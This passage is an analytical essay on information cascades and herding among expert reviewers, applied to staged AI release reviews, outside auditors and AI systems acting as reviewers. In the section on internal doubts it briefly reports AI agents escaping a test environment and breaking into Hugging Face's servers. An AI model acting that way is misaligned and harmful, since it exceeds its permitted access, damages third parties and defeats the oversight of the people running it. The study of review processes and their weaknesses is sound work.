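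*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 480 sequences in which groups of eleven people judged in turn whether a news story was true. Each person recorded a first impression, then gave a final verdict after seeing the verdicts of those before them. In two thirds of the sequences, they also saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants' first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

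Someone who knew how accurate the AI prediction and their own impression were would give the prediction about 18 times as much weight. People who saw the prediction after forming an impression gave it about half as much weight as their impression. They still treated it as equal to three or four earlier verdicts, so they trusted their own impression about as much as seven other people's verdicts. The ideal ratio of 18 depends heavily on the estimated accuracy of people's impressions, and would fall to between five and six if they were right 55% of the time. Even then, people would have overrated their own judgement far more than urn players do.

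People varied widely around this average. Most gave the AI prediction less weight than their own impression, but a minority gave it enough weight to follow it whatever they thought of the story. When the prediction was wrong, groups that saw it reached the wrong consensus more often than not. A shared source can therefore mislead a group even if most members give their own judgment too much weight.

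Urn experiments also make signals independent by design, so they cannot show whether experts would notice that they had all relied on the same faulty test. The players cannot look at a ball more closely, draw another when unsure, or tell the next player what they saw. Expert reviewers can do the equivalent of all three, which could prevent a cascade that would form in the laboratory.

Other differences could make cascades more persistent in expert review. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, players learned the right answer after every round and started again with a new urn. Reviewers may never find out that an approval was wrong, and may base their next decision on it. Urn players also risk only a dollar or two, and lose the same amount whichever way they err. Their careers don't depend on their guesses, and they don't hear a senior colleague's answer before guessing.

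## Cascades among real experts, and other causes of agreement

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what experts would have decided on their own evidence. They have to infer it from changes in voting rules, the order of decisions or the sources that people cite. Studies of drug committees and transplant waiting lists indicate that people making serious decisions follow earlier verdicts. The reason is harder to establish, because good shared evidence, concern for reputation and fear of dissenting can all produce matching verdicts.

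### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on its hardest applications. Until 2007, committee members voted aloud in the order they sat. Since August 2007, they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, then announced and explained their votes.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to look for herding. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 yes-or-no questions from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. Members voting in sequence were also about six percentage points more likely to match the vote just before theirs, after allowing for the type of question and the opinion of the FDA's own reviewers.

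The members who could not see one another's votes still all agreed on 29% of the questions, so much of the earlier unanimity would probably have occurred without copying.

To estimate how many votes changed, Newham and Midjord fitted a model in which some members vote on a private signal alone and others also learn from earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how accurate and how cautious members are when they cannot influence one another, then used the exact sequence of the open votes to estimate how much members follow earlier votes.

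In the fitted model, 48% of members take earlier votes into account, and a private signal is wrong 20% of the time. About 9% of sequential votes, or roughly one on a typical thirteen-member panel, are "herd votes", which the member would have cast the other way without seeing the earlier votes. Far more members consider earlier votes than change their own because of them, since most of their private signals agree with those votes.

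Even one herd vote in eleven can change how a committee looks to outsiders. In simulations that start from even odds, herd votes raise the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25%. This could affect FDA decisions, since the agency follows 97% of unanimous recommendations but only 82% of non-unanimous majority ones.

A herd vote is not necessarily part of a cascade. At the estimated accuracy, a few private signals are conclusive, so no run of votes could make every member's evidence irrelevant. The results are also similar whether the model's followers allow for earlier copying or mistakenly treat every vote as independent (correlation neglect), so the votes are not enough to tell which the members did.

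A second analysis of the same change, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, explains much of the drop in unanimity differently. It covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices. Members knew in advance whether they would vote in turn or simultaneously. If they expected to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons one by one, they had less need to ask for these during the discussion. Simultaneous voting meant they could no longer learn from earlier votes, so they had to ask before voting began.

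The transcripts fit this account. After the change, the share of questions addressed to a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. The content of discussions also became more varied. The paper measures this variety by giving each word a position in a mathematical space, with similar words close together, and calculating how far apart a meeting's words are. The increase in variety accounts for about 52% of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting rule is not statistically significant.

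That does not rule out herding, because the estimate of the remaining effect is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from one as large as the whole drop. A drug with many unresolved problems could also cause both a broad discussion and a split vote, although the analysis controls for several features of the product and the committee.

The two papers therefore give competing explanations for the same change. In Newham and Midjord's simulation, seeing earlier votes raises unanimity by 16 points without any change in the discussion, compared with a real gap of 19 points. If richer discussion caused half of that gap, their model probably attributes too much to herding. It may also count some persuasion as herding, because members who voted in sequence gave their reasons as they went, and a good argument might have changed a later member's vote.

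Recommendations seem to have improved too. Companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of the 70 sequential-period drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved, compared with 5 of 145 from the simultaneous period. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, 14 of 43 from the sequential period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the simultaneous period. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

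The dangers of newer drugs have had less time to emerge. After adjusting for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remains statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals does not. There is no control group because every committee changed its voting method at the same time. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years.

Votes on one device panel provide some evidence against simple cascades. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whereas in the simple binary model all dissent comes early, before the cascade begins. But the analysis included only votes with at least one dissenter, which excluded the unanimous votes where a cascade would be easiest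 to find. The pattern also appeared when members voted simultaneously, so it may have come from the discussion rather than from seeing others' votes.

### Kidneys that earlier patients refused

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, the transplant system offers it to compatible patients in order of priority until one accepts. Each patient knows that everyone ahead in the queue refused it, but not why. Only refusals can cascade, as with the journal referees described earlier.

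*The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) examines 9,384 such decisions by 338 patients in Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in line. Nationally, more than 10% of deceased-donor kidneys went to waste after repeated refusals, despite a severe shortage.

Zhang's first piece of evidence comes from 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor. On average, the kidney accepted earlier went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sorting each pair into an earlier and a later kidney guarantees a gap even if nobody learns from refusals. If every patient independently had a one in 34 chance of accepting, the two kidneys would end up about 33 places apart on average.

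The statistical models are stronger evidence. With other measured characteristics held constant, each earlier refusal lowers the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, or 37% after 33 refusals. But a kidney may collect refusals because doctors can see a flaw that the data don't record. Zhang therefore compared a model in which all patients know about such flaws with one in which each patient has a private signal, such as a physician's opinion, and also learns from earlier refusals. The learning model fitted significantly better. This result depends on the shape Zhang assumed for the signals, which could not be observed. The paper also does not establish whether patients were learning from one another or just mimicking one another.

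Zhang then used the fitted model to simulate what would happen if patients knew either more or less about the people ahead of them. A decision counts as correct if it matches what the patient would have done with full knowledge of the kidney.

| What each patient knows | Correct decisions | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal only | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Own signal and earlier refusals | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
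| Own signal and all earlier signals | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

When patients can see that others refused a kidney, they waste more good kidneys but also accept fewer bad ones. On Zhang's measure, total patient welfare is 65 if patients ignore earlier refusals, 89 if they see them, and 102 if patients also share the signals behind them. Following others was therefore better than ignoring them, as the theory predicts, and most of the remaining loss came from not knowing why others had refused.

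De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2021), in *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability*, found that British transplant centers often herd, but that this does not substantially increase the number of good organs they discard or bad ones they accept. Part of the reason is that the centers differ widely in ability. This is plausible because a skilled center has less reason to defer to others, so its decisions still reveal information about the organ. The paper warns that herding could do more damage in the United States, where the system is organized differently. *Herding in Quality Assessment*, De Mel, Munshi and colleagues' account of the same project, reports a simulation in which giving all centers an index of each organ's risk substantially reduces discards and leads the centers to choose better organs.

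### Courts that agree before a higher court disagrees

*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies the theory to American appeals courts. In its model, each court has private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret a law and can also read other appeals courts' decisions, which are informative but not binding. Later courts rely increasingly on these decisions rather than on their own reading of the law.

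For example, six appeals courts had found a basic provision of one law constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down. If six courts decided independently and each was right 70% of the time, all six would be wrong only about once in 1,400 cases. In the simple binary model, they would all be wrong 9% of the time.

A single case cannot establish that the courts copied one another, even though this contrast makes copying look like the obvious explanation. Daughety and Reinganum chose the example because the courts turned out to be wrong. The courts had all read the same statute and probably heard similar arguments, so they could have made the same mistake separately. Judges may also have motives other than getting the law right. *Careerist Judges* models a judge who learns from other courts but also considers whether a ruling will lead to an appeal.

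The paper's point about correction may matter more than the example. The Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree, so a wrong consensus is less likely to be reviewed than a split.

### Claims that grow by citation

Scientists can make a claim look well established by citing one another, even if few of them have tested it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. It mapped the citations among all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim. The 675 citations formed 220,553 citation chains supporting the claim.

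A small number of papers can form this many chains because each new paper extends all the chains that end in the papers it cites. If ten papers appear in turn and each cites all the earlier ones, they contain 45 citations but 511 chains leading back to the first paper, 256 of which start from the tenth. The tenth naive person in Eyster and Rabin's model also counts the first signal 256 times, because both totals include every possible route back to one piece of evidence.

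Greenberg identified three distortions. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or refuted the claim. Papers with no data of their own spread it further. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

Greenberg calls the result an information cascade, but it differs from the cascades in economic models, which assume that everyone sees all the earlier verdicts and draws the correct conclusion from them. Here, authors left out contrary evidence that was already in print. The network also doesn't show whether any author set aside private evidence against the claim. The pattern is closer to correlation neglect combined with selective reporting. It is worse than the model cascades in one respect, because a modest new finding may go uncited.

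Other researchers have used the method on different subjects. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network built around 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, but only two papers cited an article that questioned whether it works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about irrigation's share of food production and water use through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and counts the citation chains that end in a document that gives no source or does not make the claim.

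Evidence can also get lost as it moves up an organization. Before each space shuttle launch, NASA held flight readiness reviews at four levels, and the briefings got shorter at each level. In early 1985, engineers reported a possible link between cold weather and hot gas leaking past the rubber seals in the booster rockets. By the top-level review, their report had been reduced to a brief statement that the risk was acceptable. A seal failed on a cold morning in January 1986 and destroyed the shuttle Challenger. This was not strictly a cascade, because the senior reviewers had little independent evidence to set aside. But like later reviewers in a cascade, they received a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it.

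### Other reasons why experts agree

Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, distinguish cascades from herding that arises from reputation or direct payoffs. These causes call for different remedies. Better information about earlier reviewers' evidence can end a cascade, but it does little to sway someone who already knows the verdict is doubtful and has another reason to support it.

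Experts can agree without a cascade if they all have good evidence. FDA committee members all receive the same briefing documents, so they may agree simply because the documents are clear.

*Reputational herding* means agreeing with others to protect one's standing. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, managers imitate earlier investment decisions and disregard their own information because they want to appear able. The key assumption is that able people tend to see the same thing, while less able people make unrelated mistakes. Agreement therefore suggests ability, and a shared mistake harms a manager's reputation less than a lone one.

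Suppose half of all reviewers are able. The able ones all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while the others each get a signal no better than a coin toss. Observers later learn the truth and judge the second reviewer, assuming that both reviewers followed their own signals. The table shows the probability they would assign to the second reviewer being able.

| Second reviewer's verdict | If the first reviewer was right | If the first reviewer was wrong |
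|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 13% | 53% |

If the two reviewers' signals conflict and the starting odds were even, the first reviewer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Agreeing then gives the second reviewer an average rating of 56%, and disagreeing gives 33%. A reviewer who cares mainly about this rating would agree even if the first verdict were somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, which nobody in an information cascade would do.

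People may also gain directly from matching one another, as drivers do, or from giving one particular verdict, whatever others do. Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk study the last case in *Moral Inversion* (November 2026). Each person wants to be right but also receives a fixed "expressive payoff" for endorsing a particular one of two accounts. Everyone knows about the payoff and allows for it when interpreting earlier endorsements.

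For the release reviewers, the payoff could be the goodwill of colleagues who want the product released. That makes reviewers more willing to approve, but it also makes each approval weaker evidence that the behavior is tolerable, because everyone knows that reviewers had another reason to give it.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to even starting odds and the bounded signals used earlier, which move the odds by at most a factor of three. It expresses the reward relative to the value of a correct verdict.

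| Reward for approving | Confidence in "intolerable" needed to block | Chance that an intolerable behavior ends up approved | Chance that a lasting approval is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 33% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 44% | 67% |

Even a small reward does considerable harm here, although nobody is fooled about the reasons for the approvals. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a larger reward always makes a wrong consensus on the favored verdict more likely, and that consensus less reliable, if strong private evidence is less common than weak evidence. (More precisely, the condition is that from even odds, beliefs further from 50% are never more common than beliefs closer to it.)

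Without this condition, the result can reverse. In one example, a first endorsement is enough to start a cascade when there is little or no reward. A larger reward makes that endorsement so unconvincing that people wait for more evidence, and the eventual consensus is less likely to be wrong. But a large enough increase in the reward always makes matters worse again.

According to the paper, a known reward for approving changes reviewers' verdicts exactly as a more favorable starting belief would. An outsider who sees only the verdicts therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers were rewarded for approving or honestly began with more confidence that the behavior was tolerable.

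Some people say nothing because they fear the reaction. In 1999, an FDA committee chair asked one member to begin the vote on the painkiller Vioxx. "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question," the member replied, according to a transcript that Newham and Midjord quote. The member may have wanted to learn from colleagues, or may have wanted the protection of agreeing with them. After 2007, members voted without knowing whether they would be alone, but they still had to announce their votes publicly. Fear of being identified as a dissenter therefore cannot fully explain the committees' earlier unanimity.

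In other cases, people sincerely believe the comfortable answer. In *Groupthink*, Roland Bénabou (2013) models people who can ignore bad news because they dislike what it implies about their future. Such denial can spread if it makes things worse for others. Suppose you are on a team working on a failing project. If your colleagues face the facts, they will stop and limit the damage, so the truth is bearable. If they carry on, you will share larger losses that you can't prevent, and it becomes more tempting to ignore the warning yourself. Everyone in this model may have seen the same evidence, and no one needs to infer anything from anyone else's verdict.

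Even rational people who meet repeatedly and keep receiving new evidence can agree on a wrong choice for a long time. *Rational Groupthink* (2021), by Harel, Mossel and colleagues, models a group whose members each receive a new private signal in every period and see one another's choices but not one another's signals. Members can ignore their own signals and make the same choice for long periods because the others' agreement seems to outweigh their own evidence. When the noise in the signals follows a bell curve, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. Unlike in a permanent cascade, members eventually settle on the right choice, but adding members does little to speed this up.

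### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different reactions to a few changes. The table gives tendencies rather than strict rules, since several causes usually operate together.

| Cause of agreement | If reviewers can't see earlier verdicts | Reviewers' private opinions | After modest contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Agreement falls | Match their verdicts | Some may switch |
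| Good evidence that everyone has | Agreement stays | Match their verdicts | Few switch |
| Reputational herding | Agreement falls | May differ | Few switch until others do |
| Reward for one verdict | Agreement mostly stays | May differ | Few switch if the reward is large |
| Fear of dissent | Agreement may fall | May differ | Few admit to doubts |
| Shared wishful thinking | Agreement mostly stays | Match their verdicts | Many dismiss it |

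The FDA's change hid earlier votes from members who had yet to vote, and the drop in unanimity suggests that shared evidence was not the only cause of agreement. But this test does not separate a cascade from reputational herding, because a member who cannot see earlier votes can neither learn from them nor match them to look competent. The change also altered the discussions before the vote.

A cleaner design would randomize what each person sees. Cai, Chen and Fang, in *Observational Learning*, did this with restaurant customers. Telling diners which five dishes were most popular raised demand for those dishes by about 13% to 18%. Other diners saw dishes named without any claim about popularity, so the researchers could check whether people were learning from others' choices or merely noticing the names. None of the studies of experts described here included such a comparison.

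If the same evidence leads to a different result when different people go first, shared evidence cannot fully explain their agreement. FDA members sat in different places at different meetings, and Newham and Midjord found no link between the voting order and members' observable characteristics. Under sequential voting, people in later seats were slightly more likely to match the vote before theirs, but the trend was only marginally significant. In Zhang's data, the same patient could be near the front of the queue for one kidney and further back for the next. Because priority rules rather than chance determined these positions, Zhang had to adjust for patients' health and prospects. Neither study could use order to rule out mimicry or concern for reputation, because these also lead people to follow whoever went first.

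Comparing private and public opinions is probably the best way to detect reputational herding and fear, but none of these field studies could do it. The wording of the question matters, because a reviewer in a cascade who is asked confidentially whether approval is right will sincerely say yes. An interviewer could learn what evidence the verdict concealed only by also asking what the reviewer's own batch suggested before they saw the sheet. A reviewer who answers no to the first question approved for some reason other than a cascade.

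A simple cascade should be sensitive to even modest new public evidence. The beta amyloid literature is not a good test of this. Authors continued to support the claim although contrary results were in print, but many of them may not have known about those results. The Supreme Court's ruling is no better as a test, because lower courts must follow it whatever the reason for their earlier agreement.

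If people follow others for information, those with the strongest evidence should be the most willing to dissent. Newham and Midjord's estimates partly fit this. Regular FDA committee members had the most accurate information on average, and 38% of them were open to influence from earlier votes, compared with 55% of temporary members. But patient representatives had less accurate information and were the least open to influence, at 32%. That figure is imprecise, and patient representatives may have seen it as their job to speak for patients whatever the other members thought. Regular members may also have dissented more easily because they knew the committee well rather than because they knew more about the drug.

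## Successive reviews of a single AI model

AI developers usually review a model in stages before releasing it, and later reviewers know what earlier ones concluded. The process resembles the sequence of reviewers in the cascade model, except that later reviewers also receive long reports, can ask for more tests, and may weigh downsides that the testers don't. Outsiders can't see what each reviewer would have decided alone, so they can judge how well the cascade model fits only from how the process works.

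### Who decides, and what they pass on

Published policies from two developers show a typical order of review. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a model for dangerous abilities and write up the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for further research before it makes a recommendation. Company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

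Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, based on a written report on the model's abilities. Before going ahead, they send the board their decision, the report and any feedback from internal and external experts. Developers revise these policies often, so the details may have changed since.

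In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that sets out a similar structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. In the first, controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups. The accord describes what the companies have promised, which may differ from how they review models now.

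The table simplifies these arrangements.

| Stage | Runs its own tests | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | Yes | Results and a report that interprets them |
| Internal safety group | Usually not, but can ask for more | A recommendation |
| Executives | No | A decision |
| Board committee | No | Questions or objections |
| Outside evaluators | Sometimes | Their own findings |

Most of the people who approve a release have not tested the model themselves. Suppose a model's behavior is equally likely to be tolerable or not, a testing team gets a reassuring result from a test that is 70% accurate, and four later stages approve because of the team's report. The chance that the behavior is tolerable is still 70% after all five approvals. Someone who counted them as independent findings would put it at nearly 99%.

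Reviewers at later stages can still add information by reading critically. Suppose the safety group notices the flaw in half of all falsely reassuring results and never rejects a sound one. Its approval raises the chance that the behavior is tolerable from 70% to 82%, almost as much as a second independent test would. An approval from someone who only skimmed the summary adds no information, but both kinds of approval look the same on the record.

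### How well the cascade model fits

The cascade model assumes that reviewers decide once each, in a fixed order. Release review has a formal order, but a safety group can send an AI model back for more tests. The accord also gives the board committee several sources of information, so a concern that the internal team dismissed could still reach the committee through the auditor.

More tests improve a decision only if they could change it. Suppose two approvals have put the odds at 49:9 that a behavior is tolerable, and a third reviewer's worrying batch lowers them to 7:3. One more test with 70% accuracy would not improve the decision, since a worrying result would only produce a tie. Two more such tests would raise the chance of a right verdict from 70% to 78%, and a single test with 90% accuracy would raise it to 90%. A reviewer who asks for one modest extra check may therefore be adding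 only a formality, although the result could still help later reviewers if it is recorded.

The assumption that reviewers can see earlier verdicts fits better. Executives see a safety group's recommendation, and the board learns what the executives decided. Outside evaluators may also know that a company plans to release a model, which suggests that the company's staff found nothing disqualifying.

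The assumption that evidence is hidden is only partly true here. A long report contains more information than "approve", but its writers choose which results to highlight and which transcripts to quote. Executives who read that a model misbehaved in 0.1% of tests cannot tell whether those cases were trivial unless someone describes them. The shuttle engineers' warning about cold weather got lost this way, in a process full of meetings and documents.

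Reviewers can also talk to each other. A tester can tell the safety group that a result looks worse than the average suggests, and an executive can ask what would change the tester's mind. These conversations can prevent a cascade by revealing private evidence, but they can also spread one person's confident interpretation before the others have formed their own.

The cascade model's assumption that reviewers share the same aims is probably its least realistic. Testers, executives and board members work for or oversee the same company, but an executive has to answer for lost sales and delays as well as for harm. Their ties to the company also give all of them some reason to favor release. In the model of Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, a known reward of this kind makes each approval weaker evidence.

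A strict cascade is most plausible where reviewers have evidence of their own but record little beyond a verdict. For example, a specialist who noticed something odd while using the model might read three favorable reports, decide that the oddity is probably harmless, and sign off without mentioning it. Where reviewers have no evidence of their own, the greater danger is that readers will mistake one finding for several.

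### Doubts that a verdict may not show

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The article, published by Axios in November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

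Some employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

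These accounts are good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of how common those doubts are, because two dozen sources are not a survey and worried people may be more willing to speak to a reporter. The sources may also have influenced one another, so their number could overstate how much separate evidence they have.

The reported doubts don't fit a simple cascade very well. People in a cascade believe the group's verdict is probably right, but these employees think release would be a mistake. They are also arguing about it, at least with colleagues, and the models are still unreleased. If a company releases one, the approval alone will not show whether new evidence resolved the doubts or executives overruled them.

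In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the company's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

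Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

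The public record does not show which account is right. The dismissals could affect later reviews either way, because people respond to what they think might get them fired. If employees become unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator, they may pass on less, and the evaluator will have to rely more on official summaries. The researchers predict a chilling effect, but they are in a dispute with the company, and there are no before-and-after figures on how often staff raise concerns.

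### Why fear is different from a cascade

A reviewer in a cascade sincerely thinks approval is probably right. A reviewer who is afraid to dissent may approve a model they think should be blocked, so protecting them from the consequences of dissent would help more than sharing more evidence.

Fear also makes approvals less informative. Suppose ten reviewers judge a behavior without seeing one another's verdicts, and half of those with worrying batches approve to stay out of trouble. Each reviewer then approves 85% of the time if the behavior is tolerable and 65% of the time if it is not. Ten approvals favor the behavior being tolerable by about 15:1, compared with 4,800:1 if every reviewer had answered honestly. A block still favors the behavior being intolerable by 7:3, because nobody in the example blocks out of fear.

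The two problems can reinforce each other. Colleagues who don't realize that some approvals came from fear will give them too much weight, and may then sincerely set aside their own worries. A few silent doubters at the start could produce a real cascade among people who were never afraid.

Selective hiring can also lead to sincere agreement within a company. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay, gives the example of a decision with a 10% chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that risk vary, and if the company hires only those who think it acceptably low, every employee will honestly support the decision. Their agreement is no evidence that the risk is low, because the company never hired the people who would have disagreed. Even a confidential survey would not reveal the problem.

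The essay describes two other mechanisms. If a company replaces anyone who objects, each employee may reason that objecting would achieve nothing, even if all of them oppose the decision. A company could also divide information so that no team has enough facts to recognize a risk. This loses evidence much as a cascade does, but nobody has to follow anyone else's verdict.

The essay offers these as possibilities and does not measure how much they matter. In a reply below it, a commenter who works at OpenAI calls selective hiring "very real", saying that the people who worry most about extinction often refuse to join, or join and then leave under stress. The commenter doubts that divided information explains much and says firings over such concerns are rare. The reply does not mention the October dismissals and probably predates them. It is only one employee's impression, but it suggests that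 who joins and who stays may influence a company's judgments more than fear does.

### What outside auditors could add

The accord's signatories have now set dates for their promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
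| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee could therefore hold its first meeting before it has any outside findings to consider. Companies may also hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check.

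Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are working, not whether a particular behavior is tolerable. An auditor could correctly conclude that the monitoring recorded an incident, the internal team investigated it and the right people signed off, even if the team and those who signed off had all misjudged the danger.

Auditors would be a separate source of evidence only if they learned things that the company's reviewers did not already know. They could do this by testing the model themselves, or by choosing which raw records to examine. If they only read the company's report, they might spot weak reasoning but would probably miss whatever the report left out.

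The following calculation shows how much overlap matters. A company's test of a model gives a reassuring result, and an auditor then runs a second test. Both tests are 70% accurate and the starting odds are even, but there is some chance that the auditor's result repeats the company's, for example because both used the same faulty software.

| Chance that the audit repeats the company's result | Chance that it catches an intolerable behavior the company missed | Chance that the behavior is tolerable if both results are reassuring |
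|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 35% | 75% |
| 80% | 14% | 72% |
| 100% | 0% | 70% |

An audit that mostly repeats the company's work looks like a second opinion but adds very little evidence. However, as in Awaya and Krishna's model, a finding that contradicts the earlier result still counts fully as evidence.

Ideally, auditors should also reach a provisional conclusion before they learn the company's, or they may give their own evidence too little weight. They need to be able to report bad news without losing the contract. Because each company hires its own auditor, an auditor who wants repeat business may share some of an employee's reasons to approve. Reporting directly to the independent board committee would help if the committee can prevent executives from replacing an unwelcome auditor.

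METR's investigation for OpenAI shows that outsiders can examine a serious incident and publish a detailed account of it. But that investigation came after the harm, and an audit before release would have to find a problem that nobody has yet had reason to look for.

### AI systems as reviewers

Companies can also use AI systems to read far more test records than people could. If each system is given the earlier systems' decisions, a cascade could form in seconds. Copies of one model may also miss the same problems, so a hundred approvals from them could provide little more evidence than one.

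*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest direct experiment on herding among AI systems. The experiment concerned taste in music and used 13 language models and the lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each AI agent was given a short description of a person to play, including favorite genres. It saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

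For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. Another 5,760 worked in eight separate groups of 720, where each agent could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. Another eight groups of 720 saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs listed first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

In both kinds of group, every model's recommendations departed from what its independent agents preferred. The paper measures the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. When agents saw only the counts, the average divergence was about nine times as large as in a well-known human experiment, and when the list was also in order of popularity, it was about four times as large. Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. If two songs start with equal shares, it is about 0.02 after a shift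 to 60:40 and about 0.19 after a shift to 80:20, so tripling the shift multiplies it by more than nine. A ninefold divergence therefore does not mean that nine times as many agents followed the crowd.

When the songs were in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than independent preferences did for all 13 models. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices were closer to independent preferences than earlier ones were. The AI groups did not consistently correct themselves in this way, although Hashemi and colleagues note that they might have done so in a longer sequence.

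More capable models herded less. Models that reason step by step before answering diverged less than half as far as the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was ordered by popularity. Newer models might do better still, but herding less did not guarantee self-correction.

This is not quite an information cascade, because there is no correct song and an agent that follows the crowd has not objectively made a mistake. Part of the effect also comes from attention, since agents could recommend only the songs they had picked to read, and an overlooked song could not gain recommendations. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding but did not remove it. AI reviewers that choose which test records to open could have the same problem if they all start with the ones that earlier reviewers flagged.

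The comparison with people is rough. The human participants listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and always chose four. The popularity lists may also have influenced people partly because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed to rule out such differences as the explanation.

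A broader critique also gives reason for caution about simulated societies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026, first posted in 2025) audited 576 such simulations from 350 papers against six criteria, including whether the agents truly interact, whether the instructions push them toward a particular result, and whether they can tell what the experiment is about. About 91% of the studies failed at least one criterion, and models correctly identified the experiment in 65% of cases. When the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behavior often disappeared or reversed.

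Some studies of herding tell a single agent that, say, ten others chose A when no other agents exist, a flaw singled out in the critique. In the song experiment, however, the counts came from real choices by earlier agents. The models might still have recognized the experiment's design, which closely follows the famous human study. The critique mainly addresses claims about human society, so it applies less to a claim about how AI systems treat one another's choices. But a model that recognizes an experiment might behave differently when it reviews real safety records.

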